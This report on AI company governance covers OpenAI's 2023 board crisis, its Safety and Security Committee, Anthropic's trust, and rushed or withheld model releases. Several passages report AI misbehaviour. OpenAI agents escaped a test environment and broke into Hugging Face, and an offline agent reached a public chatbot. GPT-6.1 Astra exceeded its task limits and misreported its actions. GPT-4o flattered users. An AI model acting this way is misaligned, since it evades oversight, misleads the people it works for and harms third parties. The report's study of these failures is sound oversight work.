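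OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley of RAND. At noon on 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest, and the board made chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive.

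Microsoft learned of Altman's removal only minutes before the announcement. It said publicly that it would work with the new leadership but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

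On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to run a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Microsoft also gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

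The directors had formal authority over the company, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and no court had overruled them. But the company's value lay in people who could leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been arranging to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. We can't tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for the company or concern for their savings.

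### Conflicting accounts of the dismissal

Fried and Reiter believe safety concerns were at least part of the board's motive. They cite press reports that some directors thought Altman was selling products too hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors testified in 2026 that he had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

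The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI after his return. It found in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In its view, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

These accounts are partly compatible, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular model worries them. Neither side was impartial. The former directors were defending a decision that had led to most of them losing their seats, and OpenAI, which published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, wanted to reassure its investors and staff. The directors testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding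 agreement. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, but the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

The board's evidence against Altman came largely from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that, at the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, relying mostly on material from Murati. Once both had called for Altman's return, the directors had little to show the staff. An internal audit unit like the one Schuett proposed might have given the directors documented findings that did not depend on the two executives' continued support.

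### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

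The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return for his consent. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which they would usually have to balance against the mission.

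The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had to remain a committee of the Foundation. Under the memorandum, a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so management can't avoid this by concluding that a model falls below a threshold. If the safety lead with the worrying biology results convinced the SSC, it could order the six weeks of further testing she wanted.

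The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum also entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's staff, free of charge. These rights address part of Caputo's complaint that OpenAI's board depended on management for information. Kolter can ask his own questions, but the company's employees still run most of the tests and write most of the reports.

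The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Both states also required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board.

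The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can dismiss them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that investors could use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter think this power matters little because the Foundation can fill the vacancy with anyone it likes, but the replacement would still know why the previous director was removed.

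### Overlapping boards and weak enforcement

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director might therefore approve a launch plan for the company and later have to decide whether the Foundation should stop it. Not For Private Gain argued that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the two duties separate. If most of the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them would give it very little control over the company.

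OpenAI says the overlap helps it advance its mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". The events of 2023 partly support that argument, since the directors who tried to remove Altman had too little backing inside the company to succeed. However, a board that knows the business well and shares its aims may find fewer reasons to object.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. It owns shares in the company and holds a warrant for more, which it can use if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this deadline might bias the SSC towards speed. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. A serious accident could destroy much of that value, so the stake also gives the Foundation a reason for caution, but only about dangers that would hurt the share price.

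The attorneys general have several ways to check on OpenAI. Its executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes in control or mission. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. California can take disputes over the memorandum to court, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

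Outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security", because OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the SSC its approval right nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. Fried and Reiter doubted that the attorneys general would have the will, means or political influence to enforce the mission, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests that at least one of them has the will.

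### How the committee has used its power

Kolter gave the most useful public evidence at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is a real check on management, but his two cases can't include OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which came months later.

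The lack of resistance may mean that management accepts the SSC's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that cost the company little. The delays would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed how long each one lasted, what it cost and what the committee learned from it.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September and judged the company compliant, or presumably compliant, with 13 of its 20 commitments and potentially in breach of three. Its doubts concerned the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the company's directors. It often presumed compliance only because there was no public evidence to the contrary.

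The reviewers' main example was an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The reviewers could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC about this or earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Because the model was still under evaluation, a committee that concentrated on releases could easily have missed the danger, although the SSC's authority also covers model development.

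The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. It also cited testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company "ensures safety" while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his words are weak evidence that he had forgotten the SSC. The shortage of staff is more worrying because it leaves the committee dependent on the company for information.

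OpenAI had until late October 2026 to designate a second director who served only the Foundation. The review found that it had not yet done so. OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. The three trustees in January 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

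A special class of stock lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Fried and Reiter, in April 2026 these were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, technology executive Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic president and co-founder Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, held one of the other seats. The trust had elected a majority of the board, but only three of the seven directors were trust appointees from outside the company.

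Some decisions also need more than a simple majority. For matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, the board may need the support of either a particular investor-elected director or at least 61 per cent of its members, which means five of the seven. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on ordinary questions, but outsiders cannot tell how many important questions the agreement covers.

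NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would have to persuade the directors to do so, or replace some of those it elected and hope the new ones agreed. This route is slower and less visible than the one OpenAI's board had in 2023. It also makes a sudden crisis less likely, because the directors would hear the trustees' concerns before any vote.

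Investors can also overrule the trustees. Under the 2023 arrangements, a large majority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. Anthropic's advisers described this as a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time, but the company did not disclose the figure. Fried and Reiter call the provision a kill switch. They argue that investors probably wouldn't use it while humanity was in real danger, and that the threat of its use would mainly deter unreasonable behaviour.

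That is too optimistic about what investors would know. The safety lead's evidence was thin and might have been wrong, so investors could sincerely see a six-week delay as unreasonable, especially if a competitor released its model in the meantime. Trustees who expected that reaction might stay silent, so the shareholders would never have to vote.

The powers over outside review that Anthropic added to its Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026 could strengthen the trust by giving the trustees evidence that management did not write. The trustees still can't stop a release themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop one but has no comparable publicly known right to commission an outside review, and a body with both powers would be stronger than either.

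### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Most critics of these boards and trusts expect them to do too little, because a developer needs money from investors, and staff with shares want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that people without a financial stake may also do too much. They call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors and can put a company's mission before its investors. How well a guardian has served humanity is hard to measure, so the company can't reward success. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, little restrains those who misjudge the mission or pursue a cause of their own.

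Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave nine of the 11 board seats to independent directors who elected one another. These directors were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

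In July 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, because he also sold the ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Israeli law did not let him stop selling there while he continued to sell in Israel. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion. Unilever also announced disappointing results at about the same time, so the dispute can't explain the whole fall.

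Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's board in June 2022 by giving the local manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and later sued again. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

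Ben & Jerry's directors had harmed the company's owner and made the sales they opposed permanent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made the same kind of mistake in 2023. The board nearly destroyed the company, Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers later left to start competing businesses. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the risk that a board will harm both investors and the mission.

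The paper's sample of two companies is small, and Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. The OpenAI example also holds only if the directors acted partly out of concern for safety, which WilmerHale denied, and if the company would have kept its cautious researchers had the board done nothing. Some might have left anyway, since their disagreements with Altman began before the board dismissed him.

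Both histories also support the worry that guardians do too little. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the contracts and the money. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the staff. In each case the guardians took a dramatic step and lost to people with more practical power. Removing the guardians' protection would not have solved that problem. They needed better information and smaller powers they could use earlier, such as the SSC's right to demand more data before a release.

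Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present directors to intervene too little in the near future. The company presumably chose them to behave differently from their predecessors, and strong competitors have reduced the benefit of holding back any one developer. Fried and Reiter think the risk of directors intervening too much will grow over the decades, as new people with unpredictable views take over. Anthropic's arrangement limits that risk by making its guardians easier to remove, which also makes them less able to resist investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a summary of the argument on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that any company adopting guardians in future will copy the kill switch.

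### The planned share listings

A stock market listing can increase commercial pressure, as the study of Moody's ratings suggested. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026 and later published its prospectus. After the listing, the trust would keep its special share and its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Public investors would buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

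Through a company called Founder LLC, Anthropic's seven founders would control a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. All the Class A shares together would have the other 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders would decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them could settle most shareholder votes.

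This would protect Anthropic from outside investors who wanted it to take more risks. It would protect the company less from its own management, because the founders include the chief executive and other senior staff. The special share pays them nothing, but each also held more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic's leaders had pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces their personal interest in a high share price, but they would still gain from one, as would the charities they choose.

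The power to overrule the trust would also move towards insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees could together overrule it. The trust would gain control of the company only if enough founders left. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. On his reading, the trustees would have the least independent power while the founders agreed, and would matter most if the founders were divided or several had left.

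Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable work. Fried and Reiter point out that courts will rarely interfere with how a public benefit corporation balances its duties if its directors are informed and have no personal conflict of interest. A shareholder would therefore probably find it hard to sue Anthropic successfully for being either too cautious or too reckless.

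OpenAI reportedly planned to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, but a listing would not by itself end its Foundation's control. The Foundation can appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock, much as the Reuters trustees keep a founders share. Only the Foundation can decide to give up its special stock, and the company needs the Foundation's approval before it issues new shares that carry votes for directors.

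The SSC's position is less certain because its right to approve safety decisions depends on the unpublished contract. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to send the attorney general any material changes to that contract and to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights would continue after a listing. OpenAI could answer by publishing the contract in its prospectus, where investors would also learn which decisions the committee can block.

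## Releases that AI developers rushed, delayed or withheld

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to review important new models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had skipped this step in 2022, when it quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI staff believed that the new Bing used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft denied this at first, then acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

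Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, but Microsoft's correction confirmed the main point. Microsoft also had a good commercial reason to hurry, because it hoped to win search users from Google. Nobody had told the board about the test, so it could not have objected earlier. By Kokotajlo's account, it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

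Unnamed OpenAI employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a week, and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but was not the best way to do them.

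Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can complete every test on its list and still have no time to follow up an odd result. The fact that no catastrophe followed is weak evidence that the tests were good, because most models would cause none even if nobody tested them.

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Tests for catastrophic risks were not designed to find this problem, so even a much longer testing period might have missed it.

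### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became an obvious problem when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

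OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, with a score that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested this and several other changes separately, and each looked beneficial. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learned to agree with users.

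The finished update then went through automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, with generally good results. It also went through safety tests, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users.

Experienced staff also talked to the update at length, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process did not test for sycophancy.

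The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of ordinary users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the uneasy impressions of a few experts and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

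The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025). But OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone put the testers under pressure. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it had no public deadline to meet. Commercial considerations seem to have entered through the evidence OpenAI relied on. Users' approval is a reasonable measure of quality, but OpenAI also needs it to grow, and the figures could not separate quality from commercial value.

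Protection from removal would not have helped these testers, because nobody was threatening their jobs. A right to block the launch might have helped if they had been confident enough to use it based on a feeling, but they would probably also have blocked some harmless updates.

OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates, because there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and explain their known limitations.

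These are sensible rules, and the last one makes it less likely that a product team will avoid scrutiny by calling a change minor. But OpenAI did not say who would decide when the testers' judgment conflicted with the figures. It also did not name who decided in April, so outsiders can't tell whether the same managers would make the decision next time.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law

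OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, in an effort to regain its lead in AI coding from competitors such as Anthropic. It was the first model that the company treated as having reached its High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reported that the model had passed the company's threshold on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule out that the model had reached the High level of danger, though the results did not prove that it had.

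At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, the company might have violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

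OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The safety function therefore supported management's position, at least on this point.

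Two admissions in the system card weaken OpenAI's answer. OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also said it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the Safeguards Report its framework requires. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI therefore lacked a required safeguard by its own account.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

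OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a safety policy, since a model that is good at hacking but cannot follow a long plan is less likely to carry out serious sabotage. But the company decided the question in its own favour in the same document that announced the release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of company leaders, so nobody without a stake in the launch had to agree.

The dispute returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who said that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question was reasonable, but those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex and prove little about what it could do in February. Several experts also thought the models had crossed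 the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed, though he conceded that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer directly when asked whether the models had crossed it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. In September, after the framework was published, the Midas Project made the further allegation that OpenAI had not published these risk levels for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune. OpenAI rejected this interpretation too, and said it published the results of its assessments in its system cards and frameworks. This complaint should be easier to settle than the one about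 GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether the levels appear in OpenAI's documents, although they would still have to establish that the framework required OpenAI to publish them.

No court or regulator had publicly ruled on the February complaint by late November 2026. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but under laws older than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the two claims are unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every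 major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The older laws may suit the state because it does not have to prove what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework meant before arguing that the company's testing endangered the public. If so, the case will give little guidance on how strictly SB 53 binds a developer to its promises.

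### Restricted and delayed models at Anthropic and Meta

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction, so management could presumably have chosen otherwise.

The restriction cost Anthropic the revenue from selling the model to the general public. But claiming that a model is too powerful to sell freely is highly effective advertising, and the chosen organisations included large companies that might become better customers. Anthropic also avoided blame for any attack that a member of the public might have carried out with the model. These benefits do not show that its concern was insincere.

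Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down. The example suited his argument, because outside limits seem less necessary if companies already hold back their own unsafe models. His remark leaves unclear whether Meta's safety staff insisted on the delay or management chose it for other reasons, such as an unfinished product.

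### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

On 7 August 2026, about four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack. A White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily.

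On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and said its largest planned run of such training was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run ten days later. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to computing systems that met a stricter security standard, and safety research had priority.

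OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and began releasing it two days later. The public version had limits on its cybersecurity abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect their own systems. Some of those organisations would have paid for the full version, so OpenAI was giving up revenue.

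OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the plans for its release, so the pause on Astra broadly followed the framework. Most developers have weaker evidence that their published thresholds affect what they do. But OpenAI itself decided that Astra might have reached the threshold, only weeks after declining to say whether other models had. It presented the pauses as the company's decision, not as an order from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

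OpenAI faced other pressures to take the same course. The attack had exposed weaknesses that it would have needed to repair under any policy, and another attack would have been very hard to explain. In August a group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded information from the company. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they complained that OpenAI had let an experimental model operate without adequate safeguards or oversight.

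Outsiders also can't calculate how long the summer pauses delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date for it. The model came out less than four weeks after the first announcement.

The autumn pause followed another failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to train without internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI reported the incident on 25 September and then suspended training, testing and the use of outside tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

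This pause was broader than the summer one, had no fixed end, and was a response to something that had already gone wrong. A safety function proves its value more clearly when it stops a project before any damage, but this is harder because there is less evidence to show management.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but dropped the plan on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely or gave a false account of its actions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse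 than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

The failings were connected to GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement, which was that it was less likely than earlier models to stop when a task became difficult. An agent that persists in this way may also ignore the limits on what it is allowed to do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

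Safety staff influenced this decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the concerns came from the company's own researchers. The decision also fits the rule OpenAI announced after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, that deception could block a launch even when other results looked good. It is not known whether Jain or anyone else in the safety function could have stopped the release if management had wanted to go ahead.

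Management had several reasons to agree with her. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, particularly for companies that want to let it handle their data unsupervised. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a new model to buy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported slower development. The announcement came one day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, and California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the company the same month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

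Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict OpenAI's release standard was. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had added safeguards before it sold that model, so its decisions on the two models may be consistent. But nobody else can check this without the names and results of the evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

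The best test of a safety function would be a case where it had solid evidence of danger but the company had every other reason to release. None of the well-documented cases quite qualifies. In April 2025 the figures favoured a launch, and the testers objected only vaguely. In September 2026 the objection was specific, but the company also had legal and political reasons to support it. The two delays that Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, described in court might qualify, but their details are not public.

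### How release decisions become public

Developers themselves announced or confirmed every decision to pause, restrict or withhold a model, but outsiders learned about hasty releases in other ways. Current or former employees told newspapers about the Indian test of GPT-4 and the one-week testing of GPT-4o. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see the faults in the April 2025 update, and the Midas Project based its February complaint on OpenAI's own documents. Neither developers nor their critics have much reason to talk about releases that go smoothly.

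A developer's public record can be misleading if outsiders hear about some kinds of decisions more often than others. Suppose a developer releases 10 models despite serious doubts among its testers and holds back 10 others. If outsiders hear about a fifth of the hasty releases and four fifths of the cautious decisions, they will know of two hasty releases and eight cautious decisions. The developer will seem to have chosen caution in 80 per cent of disputed cases, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Conversely, a developer could look worse than it is if its employees disclose hasty releases while its management keeps cautious decisions secret.

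Developers also keep some cautious decisions private. The public learned of the SSC's requests for a delay only through Kolter's testimony. Management may not want customers to know that a product is late for safety reasons, or competitors to know the test results.

SB 53 does little to correct this. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written shortly before the law was adopted, warned that catching a developer's violation would depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak. Legislators had just removed the bill's requirement for outside audits, which could also have covered releases that nobody disputed.

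News of paused or cancelled releases also tends to come out sooner than news of rushed testing. OpenAI announced the end of its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of the intended launch, while the Indian test took about a year and a half to become public. The record for 2026 contains several well-publicised pauses and few leaks about rushed testing, so it may look less cautious in a year or two, once more employees have left and can describe what they saw.

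## How safety staff and outside assessors have been treated

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. A safety team needs computing power to study large models, and OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years.

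Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* described OpenAI's promise to the team as 20 per cent of the company's total computing power, but the promise was probably much smaller. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then used 1,000 over the following four years, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 20 units, or 2 per cent of the total.

In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never come close to receiving its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Nobody had settled whether the company had to provide the computing power evenly over the four years or could provide most of it at the end.

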